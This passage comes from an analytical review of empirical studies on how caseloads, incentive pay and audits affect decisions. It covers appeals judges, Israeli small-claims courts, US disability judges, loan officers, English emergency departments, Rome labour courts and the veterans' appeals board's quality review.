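| Plaintiff won everything claimed | 9% → 26% | 11% → 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% → 47% | 34% → 36% |

Judges used the time they gained from the extra staff to handle their remaining cases more carefully, and did not close them noticeably sooner. Ash and MacLeod found much the same in US state supreme courts when other judges took over part of those courts' work.

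Plaintiffs may have gained for several reasons. A plaintiff has to prove her claim, so a judge with little time may leave things as they are. Engel and Weinshall also suggest that busy judges prefer compromises because neither side is then likely to appeal. This is less convincing for small claims, because the parties appealed only two of the sampled cases. If busy judges preferred compromises, outright defeats should also have become more common once judges had time, but the share of plaintiffs who won at least something did not reliably change. The main change was that more plaintiffs won everything, which suggests that busy judges had been awarding or encouraging partial sums in cases where the full claim was good. If the judges had simply lowered the standard for plaintiffs, more plaintiffs should have won something.

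The increases in decisions on the merits, written rulings and full victories persist in all of Engel and Weinshall's checks, including when they compare each judge only with herself. The evidence for the fall in settlements weakens when they allow for the small number of districts, and an increase in the use of witnesses disappears when they account for the type of case.

The effects are still surprisingly large. A 14 percent lighter caseload gives a judge about 16 percent more time per case, yet decisions on the merits doubled. Small claims are only about 14 percent of civil filings, so judges could have spent much more time on them without using all the hours they gained. But the data cover only two affected districts and one year of cases on either side of the drop in caseloads, so something else that changed there between 2011 and 2014 could account for part of the difference.

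### When a disability judge retires

When a judge in a US disability hearing office retires, the remaining judges get more cases, but the rules and everyone's pay stay the same. The office assigns claims by rotation, so the mix of claims each judge receives should not change. In *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, Shumway and Wilson (2022) found that the remaining judges completed 5 percent more cases for about six months after a colleague retired.

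The share of claims the judges approved fell by 1 percent. A judge who had been approving 50 percent of her claims, for example, would now approve 49.5 percent. The change is small for any one judge, but Shumway and Wilson calculate that 16,600 claimants in their sample went without benefits they would otherwise have received.

This is better evidence than the testimony of disability judges who said that pressure leads them to approve more claims. But pressure could still have led to some extra approvals of well-documented claims, even if approvals fell slightly overall.

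Slightly shorter searches for proof could lower approvals by 1 percent even if judges became no stricter. In the earlier example of an office that refuses every claim unless the judge finds the proof, a 5 percent increase in cases would cut her search from 20 hours to about 19, and approvals would fall by 1.6 percent. The hours are invented, so the close match proves little. A retirement may also disrupt an office in other ways, for instance if the remaining judges inherit files that someone else had half prepared.

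### Added seats in state appeals courts

If overloaded appeals judges reverse less often, they should reverse more often when a legislature adds judges to their court. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested this with more than 700,000 opinions issued by 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Each added seat was associated with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, which averaged about 27 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.31 to +1.31 points, so the true effect could be zero. Howell's results table gives a smaller estimate, 0.3 points, which is also compatible with no effect.

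With that margin of error, Howell would have had at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was 1.2 points per seat or larger. For a court that gained six judges, that means a rise of about 7 points, from 27 to 34 percent. Howell would have missed an effect of 4 points, like the one Huang found, about two times in three.

The main estimate may be even less informative than its margin of error implies. As Howell describes it, the calculation links each year's reversal rate to the seats a legislature added that year. But governors take time to fill new seats and judges take time to decide appeals, so Howell expects any effect to appear one or two years later. A separate analysis follows courts for up to five years after a large expansion and finds no clear pattern, but it covers only four courts, those of Colorado (expanded in 1974), Michigan (1974), Virginia (2021) and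 Arizona (2022). The estimates ranged from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 0.6, depending on how Howell defined a large expansion.

Howell used software to extract the outcome of each case from the text of the opinion, and its results disagreed with Howell's own reading in about 14 of 100 test cases. The data don't show how many cases each judge had, so caseloads may have grown as fast as the courts did. New judges may also have different views from the old ones.

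Howell thinks the lack of a clear result comes from CourtListener, the online collection of opinions behind the state study, being too noisy to show the effect. Howell found the same drops in Second Circuit reversals as Huang when using the official records Huang used, but no drop when using CourtListener. That collection has nearly all published opinions but far fewer of the short unpublished decisions that courts issue in routine cases. Another possibility is that the Second Circuit kept reversing as often in the cases it considered important enough for a published opinion and gave the rest less scrutiny.

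### More defaults, but not clearly a new threshold

| Study | Change in load | Default outcome | Change in decisions | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Caseload up more than 40% | Ruling stands | Reversals down about 4 points | Reversal rate only |
| Engel and Weinshall | Cases per judge down about 14% | Plaintiff gets nothing | Full victories up from 9% to 26% | Work done on each case |
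| Shumway and Wilson | Decisions up 5% for six months | Claim refused | Approvals down 1% | Approval rate only |
| Howell | One or more judges added | Ruling stands | No clear change | Reversal rate only |

In the three studies with a clear result, judges with more cases were more likely to leave things as they were, and judges with fewer cases were less likely to. Patent examiners with less time also moved toward their default, which is to grant the patent.

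Larger changes in caseload didn't consistently produce larger changes in outcomes. The largest change in outcomes came in Israel, where caseloads changed by about a seventh. This may be because judges in small claims cases are unusually free to choose between a quick compromise and a full decision, whereas a disability judge has to rule on nearly every claim.

None of the researchers knew which cases deserved to win, so none can show that judges changed their threshold. The Israeli results suggest instead that judges changed how much work they put into each case. A higher threshold is most plausible in Huang's results, because reversals may have dropped too much to be explained only by judges searching less for errors, and because appeals judges must already defer to trial courts on many questions, with no exact legal rule for how much.

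The opinions might show whether judges in the circuits with surging caseloads were missing errors. Huang suggests checking whether these judges more often excused an error as harmless or held that the appellant had raised it too late. If they did, they were finding the errors but demanding more before reversing. If the judges never mention the errors in their opinions, but experts who reread the trial records can find them, the judges probably missed them.

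## Targets and pay schemes tested for their effect on decision quality

Unlike the surge of appeals that overloaded the US circuit courts, targets and pay schemes are chosen by institutions, and some choices may do less harm than others. Banks and hospitals are good places to compare these choices because they eventually learn whether a borrower repaid or a patient survived, while courts and patent offices rarely learn so clearly whether a decision was right.

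### Paying for approvals or for repayment

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, paid about 200 Indian loan officers to assess real applications for small business loans. A bank had already processed the applications and knew which borrowers had repaid, so the researchers could pay officers immediately based on how the loans they approved had turned out. In each one-hour session, an officer judged six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant the bank had refused. Officers didn't know these proportions.

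The researchers varied the pay at random. The table shows how many rupees an officer earned for each decision and how likely repayment had to be for approving to pay better than refusing.

| Scheme | Approve, borrower repays | Approve, borrower defaults | Refuse | Approving pays better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak outcome pay | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Strong outcome pay | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
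| Volume pay | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Under strong outcome pay, for example, approving a loan earns 50 if the loan is repaid and loses 100 if it defaults, so approval earns money on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

Officers on weak outcome pay approved 71 percent of applications. Volume pay raised approvals of both good and bad loans, by about 8 percentage points overall. Strong outcome pay lowered approvals by less than 4 points overall, but by 11 points among loans that went on to default. Under strong outcome pay, the bank would have earned $149 to $176 more on each approved loan. Volume pay would have reduced its profit per loan by up to 5 percent of the median loan, or about $320.

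Officers also read more of each file under strong outcome pay. They opened 0.4 more sections than the usual five when reading was free, and about one more than the usual four when most sections cost three rupees each. Volume pay didn't clearly reduce reading on average, though a meaningful drop is within the margin of error. Officers from private banks, about a quarter of the group, did read much less under volume pay.

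Volume pay therefore seems mainly to have lowered the decision threshold, since most officers looked at about as much evidence as before and approved more loans of every kind. Strong outcome pay improved discriminability, as officers learned more about each applicant and used that information to pick out bad loans without refusing many more applications overall.

Under volume pay, officers still refused about a fifth of applications, though an officer who cared only about money would have approved them all without opening a file. Cole and colleagues attribute the refusals to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations.

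The experiment is better evidence about the effect of paying for one outcome than about the effect of haste. Officers could finish early or late, and under volume pay they earned nothing for a refusal. A quota that counts every closed case, like the 2018 immigration quota, doesn't directly favor approval in this way.

In January 2005, a large US bank moved about half the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80 percent of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) used more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005 to compare these officers with their colleagues. The bank had picked the officers according to which of two old computer systems held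 their personnel records, and both groups had made similar decisions the year before.

The bank hoped that its officers would find new customers. They brought in no more applications, and the applicants were no better, but the officers made 31 percent more loans and the average loan was 15 percent larger. They reached decisions about three days sooner, in a process that usually took 40 days. The share of loans that defaulted within a year rose by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, from 4.3 percent.

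If the loans that officers would have made anyway kept defaulting at the old rate, about 9 percent of the extra loans defaulted, more than twice the usual share. The true figure is probably lower, because officers also enlarged their other loans and larger loans defaulted more often. Still, the estimate suggests that the extra loans were much worse than the average loan. The bank introduced all three rewards together, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from the reward for speed. Officers saved only three days, so the rewards for volume probably caused most of it.

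### Damage that didn't show in the file

A manager who checked the pilot's paperwork would have noticed little, because the approved borrowers had the same credit scores as borrowers elsewhere in the division and the officers' own risk ratings were no worse on average. But officers were making less use of what they learned from interviewing business owners and following up on discrepancies. In the pilot, a poor rating from the officer had two thirds less effect on approval than elsewhere in the division, and officers relied nearly twice as heavily on outside credit scores. Their ratings also stopped predicting which borrowers would default.

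The Indian officers also rated the same loans as safer, by up to 0.16 standard deviations, when they were paid by volume, even though the ratings didn't affect their earnings. They may have looked less hard for faults, raised ratings to avoid approving loans they had recorded as poor, or persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. Whatever the reason, a bank that paid for volume could end up with riskier loans that had safer ratings.

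As a safeguard, the US bank let officers take part in the bonus scheme only if reviewers found unsatisfactory work in no more than 5 percent of their approvals. Defaults rose anyway, perhaps because reviewers can't easily detect doubts that an officer ignored and never wrote down. The bank's risk managers found the problem by tracking defaults monthly. On their advice, the bank ended the pilot in early 2006, about a year after it began.

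Officers also found ways to earn more without helping customers or making the bank safer. In the pilot, they approved more money than the applicant had asked for in 17 percent of loans, compared with about 3.5 percent elsewhere. An earlier draft of the study, *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), reported that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to be poor. Croatian judges also hurried to close cases at the end of the month.

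Removing loan officers' discretion doesn't necessarily stop them from gaming the system. *Loan officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* examined loan decisions based only on hard information, such as figures an officer enters into a scoring system. Officers who were paid more for higher loan volume repeatedly tried to get applications over the cut-off. Loans that took more attempts were more likely to default, so the officers were probably not just correcting mistakes.

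Banks may knowingly accept worse lending decisions. In a model by Heider and Inderst (2012), strong competition can make finding borrowers more important, leading a bank to ignore what its loan officers learn about applicants and pay the officers as salespeople.

### Waiting for the outcome

When loan officers are paid for repayment, a flattering file is worth much less to them because they lose money if the borrower defaults. Outside an experiment, however, the bank has to wait to see whether the borrower repays. In the Indian data, more than 90 percent of defaults came in the first five months of a loan. Cole and colleagues found that even a three-month delay in pay considerably weakened the effect of strong incentives tied to loan outcomes. In one comparison, officers opened about 1.7 fewer sections per file when they had to pay to see them and their earnings were delayed.

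The same delay made volume pay less harmful, and officers approved more profitable loans than when they received it at once. Delay therefore weakens whatever behavior a scheme encourages, so it protects decision quality only if the scheme encourages the wrong behavior. The protection in the Indian experiment came from rewarding repayment and penalizing default. A real bank would probably get a smaller benefit than the experiment suggests.

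The researchers also tried a scheme in which officers began a session with 200 rupees and could lose it by approving bad loans. Officers seemed to read slightly more and approve slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

Outcome pay also cannot penalize wrong refusals, only wrong approvals, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. This did little harm in the experiment, where officers on strong outcome pay refused few additional applicants. It would matter more for asylum or disability claims, where a wrong refusal can be the worse mistake.

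Outcomes can also improve without better decisions. In *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior*, Behr, Drexler and colleagues studied a bank that rewarded loan officers for volume and penalized them for poor loan performance. Officers in danger of losing their bonuses put more effort into finding new borrowers and monitoring existing ones. Closer monitoring might reduce defaults even if officers were no better at choosing whom to lend to.

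### A time limit that may have saved lives

From 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government relaxed this to 95 percent in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. By 2011, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for every patient who stayed longer than four hours, while it earned about $140 from an average patient.

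The four-hour target applied to every hospital at once, and no systematic records of earlier waits exist, so Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, had to estimate what would have happened without it. They used 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. Far more patients left just before four hours than at any nearby time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the stays on either side of this spike to estimate how many of the patients in it would otherwise have left later. They then compared the outcomes of patients who left in the hour before the limit with the outcomes they would have expected for the same mix of patients without a target.

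The target shortened affected patients' stays by an average of 21 minutes. Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent. After a year, the reduction was about 3 percent.

Gruber and colleagues think patients survived because they got treatment sooner. The target shortened stays most for people with the most dangerous conditions, and deaths fell most among them, although their admissions rose no more than other patients'. When hospital wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients to meet the target, yet deaths fell by about as much as at quieter times, so it is unlikely that the extra admissions saved lives. Deaths from strokes and respiratory disease fell, as one would expect if speed mattered, while deaths from cancer did not.

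About 55 percent of the time the target saved came from shorter waits before treatment, and the other 45 percent came from less time in treatment in the emergency department. But patients had as many emergency treatments as before and slightly more tests, and those who needed a specialist reached one sooner.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledged on VoxEU, an economics website, that their comparisons between groups of patients don't prove it. The mortality estimate also assumes that the patients whom doctors moved before the limit were similar to those who stayed longer. The patients moved early were similar in age but had slightly worse past health, which if anything would make the estimate too low.

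A later study supports the idea that long waits are dangerous, but it also makes the estimated 0.4-point fall in deaths from saving 21 minutes look rather large. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED* reports that the study covered more than 5 million patients in England and found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival. If the comparison is with patients admitted at four hours, that is 0.3 to 0.6 extra deaths per 100 patients for each additional hour. The earlier estimate is equivalent to about 1.1 per 100 for each hour, even though it includes many patients who were not ill enough to need admission.

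Hospitals also gamed the target. The share of patients admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, about 12 percent, but the extra admissions led to no clear increase in procedures or days in the hospital. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many were placeholders, which stopped the clock and raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. Staff also shifted attention from some newly arrived patients to similar ones who were close to the time limit. Falsification seems to have been rare. The researchers estimated from the last digits of recorded times that hospitals had misreported fewer than 1 percent of them.

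Doctors near the deadline in effect lowered their threshold for admission, the quickest acceptable outcome for marginal cases, as the conjecture about least work predicts. Admission was expensive but fairly safe, because it passed an uncertain case to someone who could examine it further. The same target could have been much more dangerous if sending patients home had been the easiest way to meet it.

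### Reordering hearings in Rome

Judges at the labor appeals court in Rome heard cases faster without any target or reward. An average case there needed 2.3 hearings of about 20 minutes each. At the end of each hearing, the judge booked the next one at the back of the queue, usually about nine months away. By then she had seen hundreds of other cases and had to relearn this one from her notes.

For *Multitasking, Multi-Armed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary* (2016), Bray, Coviello and colleagues persuaded the president of one section of the court to try a different way of scheduling hearings. From January 2011, its six judges estimated how many hearings each new case would need and booked them all at the start, at least six weeks apart.

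Suppose a judge has two cases that need two hearings each. If she alternates between them, she finishes one at the third hearing and the other at the fourth. If she completes one before starting the other, she finishes them at the second and fourth, so one case ends sooner and neither ends later. This works when a case she has already started is more likely to finish at its next hearing than a new case is at its first. Bray and colleagues confirmed this in Rome, where 29 percent of first hearings ended the case, compared with 37 percent of second hearings and 45 percent of third hearings.

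The six judges who changed methods shortened their average case by 111 days, or 12 percent, relative to the 44 who kept the old method. Their cases still took longer than in earlier years because the whole court was slowing down, but the increase was smaller than their colleagues'. The gaps between their days in court grew slightly relative to their colleagues', so they didn't achieve this by working harder.

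Only six judges took part, and they had not joined at random. To check whether chance could explain the results, the researchers relabeled random groups of judges as the participants 10,000 times. Fewer than 20 of these groups showed larger improvements on all the main measures, including appeals.

The share of the six judges' decisions that went on to Italy's supreme court fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to other judges' decisions, or by 1.5 to 2.5 points in other versions of the analysis. The six judges thought they ruled more fairly because they remembered more of each case.

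This evidence is weaker than it looks. The appeal records cover only cases that ended before February 2012, 13 months into the trial. The median case took almost two years, so most of these cases had probably begun under the old schedule. In the simplest analysis, the appeal rate also fell in both groups, from 11.4 to about 1.4 percent for the six judges and from 7.8 to 1.5 percent for the others. One likely reason is that many appeals against recent decisions were not yet in the records. If the six judges' rate had fallen in the same proportion as their colleagues', it would have reached 2.2 percent, so their improvement beyond that was less than one percentage point. The trial provides fairly good evidence that the judges saved time and no sign that their decisions got worse, but it doesn't establish that their decisions had improved.

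### When a speed measure is safe

| Scheme | Speed or volume | Quality | What protected it, or failed to | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume pay in India | Approvals up 8 points | More bad loans approved | Only officers' concern for their reputations | Inflated risk ratings |
| Strong outcome pay in India | Approvals down less than 4 points | Bad loans approved 11 points less often | Penalty for default | None reported |
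| Volume and speed bonus at a US bank | 31% more loans, decisions 3 days sooner | Defaults up 1.2 points | 5% limit on poor work failed; monthly tracking of defaults ended the scheme | Loans larger than requested |
| Four-hour target | Stays 21 minutes shorter | 30-day deaths down 0.4 points | Earlier treatment | Placeholder admissions |
| New hearing order in Rome | Cases 111 days shorter | No sign of harm | Shorter gaps between hearings | None reported |

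A speed measure is safest when people can meet it by cutting the time a case sits idle. The Rome judges did this by closing nine-month gaps between hearings. Before setting a target, an agency could check for such gaps by recording how long files sit untouched. A patent examiner's time allotment covers only the hours she spends examining, so cutting it reduces the examination itself.

Speed can also improve results directly if delay makes the case worse, as the four-hour target suggests for strokes and infections. A disability claimant suffers from a long wait too, but a faster decision isn't more likely to be correct, so the agency has to weigh the hardship of waiting against any extra errors.

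The easiest way to meet a target should be a decision that can be corrected later. If an emergency doctor admits a patient who may not need it, a specialist can still reassess the case. A mistake is much harder to correct when an immigration judge orders the removal of someone who missed the hearing.

The Indian experiment suggests that pay should not favor one outcome unless the decision-maker also loses something when that outcome proves wrong. Such a penalty must be based on a result that arrives soon and that the decision-maker can't easily alter. Loan defaults meet these conditions reasonably well, but court rulings on patents come too late.

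If results come too late to affect pay, someone outside the pay scheme can still monitor them and stop the scheme, as the US bank's risk managers did. A limit on poor work protects less when reviewers see only part of what went wrong, as with the bank's 5 percent limit and the 15 percent limit on immigration judges' returned decisions. The extra weight for quality in the 2026 patent appraisal plan will help only if supervisors' reviews catch the errors caused by haste.

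None of these trials tested whether matching credit to difficulty protects quality. Matching should give decision-makers less reason to put off hard cases, but it doesn't guarantee enough time for them. Patent examiners get more hours for complex work and Croatian judges get more points, yet both groups still showed signs of haste. A direct test would give two groups of decision-makers the same total workload, with one group getting equal credit for every case and the other getting credit according to difficulty. Independent experts would then decide a sample of both groups' cases again.

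## Audits of decisions and what they changed

The US bank that paid its loan officers for volume also had reviewers check the loans they approved, and defaults rose anyway. Agencies that hurry their judges and examiners rely on similar audits, in which someone checks decisions against a standard other than speed. How much audits help depends on when the auditors look, which decisions they choose and what happens after they find a mistake.

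### Choices in designing an audit

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, staff attorneys read a sample of draft decisions before the judges issue them, so mistakes can be corrected before they reach the veteran. The Social Security Administration checks some disability decisions after the judge has issued them but before payments begin, and it has 60 days to correct them. It reviews others only after payments have started. These later reviews don't delay cases, but *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) points out that feedback may have little value for a judge who no longer remembers the case.

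Auditors who pick decisions at random can estimate how often an office makes mistakes, but they spend much of their time on easy cases. If they pick decisions by judges with unusual records, they will probably find more mistakes per file but learn less about ordinary judges. Checking only grants or only refusals gives judges a reason to prefer the outcome nobody checks.

An audit's consequences for a judge range from a memo the judge may ignore to dismissal, which can take years. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017) describes a disability judge whose decisions were found to break agency policy in two successive reviews. The judge returned to work after training each time. After a third review found the same problems, the agency put the judge on leave in May 2014 and sought dismissal, but the hearing did not begin until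 2017.

Audits also take staff time, so an agency may audit least when its decision-makers are most rushed. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that the appeals office of the US immigration service cut back supervisors' review of some draft decisions as its caseload grew. At the Social Security Administration, pressure to produce made it hard for the quality staff to carry out their reviews.

### Random checks at the veterans' board

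The veterans' board set up its review program in 1998. Full-time staff attorneys read a random 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote the judge a memo so that the judge could correct the draft. Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike in every other respect. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016.

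The review did not appreciably change how often veterans appealed, or how often the court overturned decisions or sent them back. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as precise, so they are unlikely to have missed a large effect by chance.

One reason is that the reviewers were lenient. According to SIEPR, they identified defective reasoning one sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. But leniency can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the court would have sent back 8 of every 100 decisions because of defective reasoning. If the reviewers had caught a sixth of these and the judges had fixed them properly, the court would have sent back fewer than 7. That drop should have been visible among tens of thousands of reviewed decisions. Either the reviewers mostly flagged problems that didn't concern the court, or the judges often left the problems in or fixed them badly.

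GAO's *Board of Veterans' Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (2023) found that judges could decline to correct errors the board's reviewers had agreed on, and that the board didn't track whether judges made the corrections. Board officials told GAO they were unsure that tracking would be useful, because judges have the final say. Without tracking, the board can't tell whether its reviewers are missing important errors or finding them but judges aren't correcting them.

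Ho and colleagues think the program's weakness was probably deliberate. The board's official accuracy score was based on the reviewers' findings, so each additional error they recorded made the board look worse. The board reported scores of 91 to 95 percent to Congress for more than a decade, and such measures affect its funding, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude from internal documents and interviews with officials that the board used the program to reassure Congress. Ames, who had run the program, told Stanford News that talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number". He knew the program unusually well but may also have had an interest in explaining why it failed.

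The score was once misleading in the opposite direction. In 2002, GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* criticized the board for understating its accuracy by counting flaws, such as formatting errors, that would never lead the court to return a case. GAO's *Board of Veterans’ Appeals Has Made Improvements in Quality Assurance* (2005) reported that the board had taken steps to change how it calculated the score. Ignoring trivial flaws was sensible, but the change shows how much a score depends on what the agency decides to count.

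Under the current rules, a mistake counts as an error only if most of the reviewing attorneys and their chief agree that it fits the board's written definition. Even with this strict standard, they found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled in fiscal 2022 under the newer of the board's two appeal systems, which gives the 91.9 percent accuracy the board reported for that system. GAO could not verify the board's scores for two of the four years it examined because the board had lost the original data. A single official calculated the scores, and nobody checked the work.

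Ridgway and Ames (2018), in *Misunderstanding Chenery*, argue that the court sends most cases back only for a fuller explanation and that much of this effort is wasted. If they are right, their argument defends the board but also weakens the study, because reviewers could have corrected real mistakes without reducing the number of cases the court returned. But a veteran whose wrong refusal became a grant would have had little reason to appeal, and appeals did not fall either. The reviews therefore seem unlikely to have changed many refusals. They might have prevented some wrong grants, which the study could not detect because veterans don't appeal those.

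The comparison measures only the effect of having a reviewer read a particular draft, so it also can't show whether the program improved every judge's work. If judges took more care because reviewers might read any of their drafts, or learned from earlier memos, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would both have improved. A large deterrent effect is doubtful, though, because judges had little reason to fear memos they could ignore.

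### Reviewing unusual disability judges

The Social Security Administration reviewed outlier judges most closely. Between 2009 and 2011, it analyzed its decision records to find common errors and judges who granted or refused an unusually high share of claims. In May 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* profiled a judge who granted nearly every claim and heard a disproportionate number of one attorney's cases. Congress held a hearing two months later.

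The agency took three main steps. It retrained its judges to apply its policies, gave them software for comparing their decisions with their colleagues', and began "focused reviews", in which staff examined a judge's past decisions, 99 on average. *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment* (Hoynes, Maestas and Strand, 2023) covers about 4.1 million decisions from 2007 to 2015. The grant rate at hearings fell by 22 percentage points over those years. Strand works for the agency, which also funded the research.

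Hoynes and colleagues attribute between 6.2 and 8.0 points of the fall, or 28 to 36 percent, to policy changes. About 4 of those points came from new judges, who granted fewer claims than existing judges. The new training accounted for about 2 more, and conditions in each office for another 2. Changes in the economy and in the mix of claims explained almost none of the fall. The researchers could not estimate the comparison software's effect because every office received it at the same time.

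The training estimates rely on judges having attended in different summers. After training, grant rates fell by 2.1 percentage points among judges in place before 2008, 1.3 points among those hired in 2009, and 1.8 points among those hired in 2010. Judges hired in 2008 showed no clear change. From 2011, new judges arrived already trained, and each year's recruits had grant rates between 7 and 14 points lower than those of the longest-serving judges. Nobody can separate how much of this gap came from their training and how much from the kind of people the agency was hiring. The 2008 recruits, who had started under the old training, already had grant rates 3.4 points lower than those of longer-serving judges.

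Judges who had gone through a focused review granted 4.5 percentage points fewer claims, but their office colleagues' rates did not noticeably change, although some administrators had believed that reviewing one judge would influence the others. The 4.5-point estimate is less certain than it looks because the statistical model, as Hoynes and colleagues describe it, has a baseline for each office, month and group of recruits but not for each judge. Comparing reviewed judges with their colleagues would therefore understate the drop if reviewers mostly chose lenient judges, and overstate it if they mostly chose strict ones, whose rates were already low.

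For a report published in February 2012, the Inspector General's auditors picked out the 12 judges with the highest grant rates in fiscal 2010 and the 12 with the lowest. A follow-up found that 13 of the 24 were still deciding cases in fiscal 2016. Four of the six who had gone through a focused review were no longer at the extremes, compared with three of the seven who had not. These groups are too small to show that the reviews made a difference, and judges with extreme rates in one year will often have less extreme rates later, whether or not anyone reviews them.

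One judge's grant rate dropped from 96 to 76 percent after two focused reviews and training. The national average fell by 12 points over the same years, so the judge's rate might have fallen anyway.

### What else lowered the disability grant rate

About 14 points of the 22-point fall remain unexplained. Publicity could account for some of them, because the newspaper story and the hearing in Congress gave judges everywhere reason to worry about looking too generous. Comparing judges with one another would not reveal such an effect, or any effect of the new software, because both would have reached all the judges at once.

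The agency also closed off a quick way to approve claims. From late 2007, it had allowed senior attorneys to approve a claim on the written file, without a hearing, if the evidence was strong enough. They couldn't refuse claims, so any they didn't approve went to a judge. The attorneys approved 45,000 claims in 2010, the peak year. Their approvals then declined as the agency tried to make decisions more consistent, and judges also approved fewer claims without a hearing. Offices where more judges approved claims this way had higher grant rates. This fits the conjecture that hurried decision-makers favor the outcome that takes the least work, since the fastest route could end only in a grant. But once Hoynes and colleagues accounted for approvals without a hearing, offices with more senior attorneys per judge had slightly lower grant rates, so the number of people allowed to make such approvals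 can't explain the pattern by itself.

Judges were also deciding fewer cases by the end of the period. According to the Inspector General, 59 percent met the expectation of at least 500 cases in fiscal 2010, compared with 26 percent in fiscal 2016. If haste leads judges to approve claims, as some of them have said, a slower pace would have lowered the grant rate even without audits. But in the study of judges whose colleagues retired, judges approved slightly fewer claims when they had more to decide. A slower pace is therefore a possible but not especially likely explanation for the lower grant rate.

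### Better decisions or stricter ones

The lower grant rate could mean that judges had become better at telling which claims qualified, or only that they had become stricter. Nobody re-decided the disability claims to check, so the evidence is indirect.

Judges' grant rates fell sharply between 2007 and 2015, but the differences between judges narrowed only slightly. The rate fell by 22 percentage points for judges at the 75th percentile, by 20 at the median and by 18 at the 25th percentile, so the gap between fairly lenient and fairly strict judges narrowed by 4 points. If these judges heard similar claims, the minimum share of cases on which they would disagree also fell by 4 points.

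The reforms also did not prevent some newly hired judges from being unusually strict or lenient. In fiscal 2016, the 12 strictest judges granted between 13 and 20 percent of claims, and the agency had hired nine of them since fiscal 2010. It had hired four of the 12 most lenient judges over the same period. Recruits made up a growing share of all judges, which partly explains their presence in both groups, but not why they were so much more common among the strictest.

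Refused claimants' later work and earnings give some indication of whether they qualified. Hearing offices assign claims to judges more or less at random, so Hoynes and colleagues could compare similar people who got different answers only because of the judge. Four years later, refusal had raised the share of marginal claimants in paid work by 22 percentage points and the share earning more than the agency's limit for "substantial gainful activity" ($1,000 a month in 2010) by 14 points.

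A person who can earn above that limit does not normally qualify for benefits. For about 14 in every 100 marginal claimants, refusal led to earnings above the limit, so it may well have been the right decision for them, though some may have recovered since the hearing. Most of the others did not earn that much. The earnings records don't show whether they were unable to work or could work but couldn't find a job.

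These effects on earnings are 12 to 15 percent smaller than those French and Song estimated for claims from the 1990s. Hoynes and colleagues take this as a sign that judges had become stricter. When judges are stricter, the people they narrowly refuse are in worse health, so refusal leads fewer of them back to work. The job market had also changed, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the fall in nearly all judges' grant rates. The most likely explanation is that judges did become stricter. Whether that reduced errors depends on how many of the earlier grants were wrong, and Hoynes and colleagues leave open whether the reforms improved the choice of who gets benefits.

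### Checking only one outcome

An audit can change how likely a claim must be to qualify before a judge grants it, even if the auditors never make a mistake. Suppose a judge considers wrong grants and wrong refusals equally bad, so she grants any claim that is more likely than not to qualify. The agency then starts to check grants but not refusals, and the prospect of a reprimand makes a wrong grant twice as bad for her as a wrong refusal. She will now grant a claim only if the chance that it qualifies is above two thirds.

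| | No audit | Audit of grants only |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying claims refused | 16% | 26% |
| Other claims granted | 16% | 9% |
| Grant rate | 50% | 42% |
| Share of grants that are wrong | 16% | 11% |
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 16% | 17% |

The auditors would report a success, because the grants they check now contain fewer mistakes. But the judge makes slightly more mistakes overall, and the additional ones are all among the refusals, which the auditors don't check. If they checked only refusals, the additional mistakes would be among the grants instead, and her grant rate would rise to 58 percent.

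Judges rarely start from a neutral position, because appeals expose some mistakes more than others. A disability judge has a reason to grant doubtful claims, because appeals mainly expose wrongful denials. An audit of grants could move her threshold for granting claims back toward neutral. An agency therefore needs to know which mistakes appeals already expose before it chooses what to audit.

In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration's "Bellmon Review" initially audited judges who were especially inclined to grant claims. An association of judges sued, and a federal court criticized the agency's "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates" and suggested that the review may have been meant to lower them. Litigation and political opposition ended the program. The agency's later focused reviews could cover judges with very high or very low grant rates, but the Inspector General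 reports that such a rate alone was not enough to start one.

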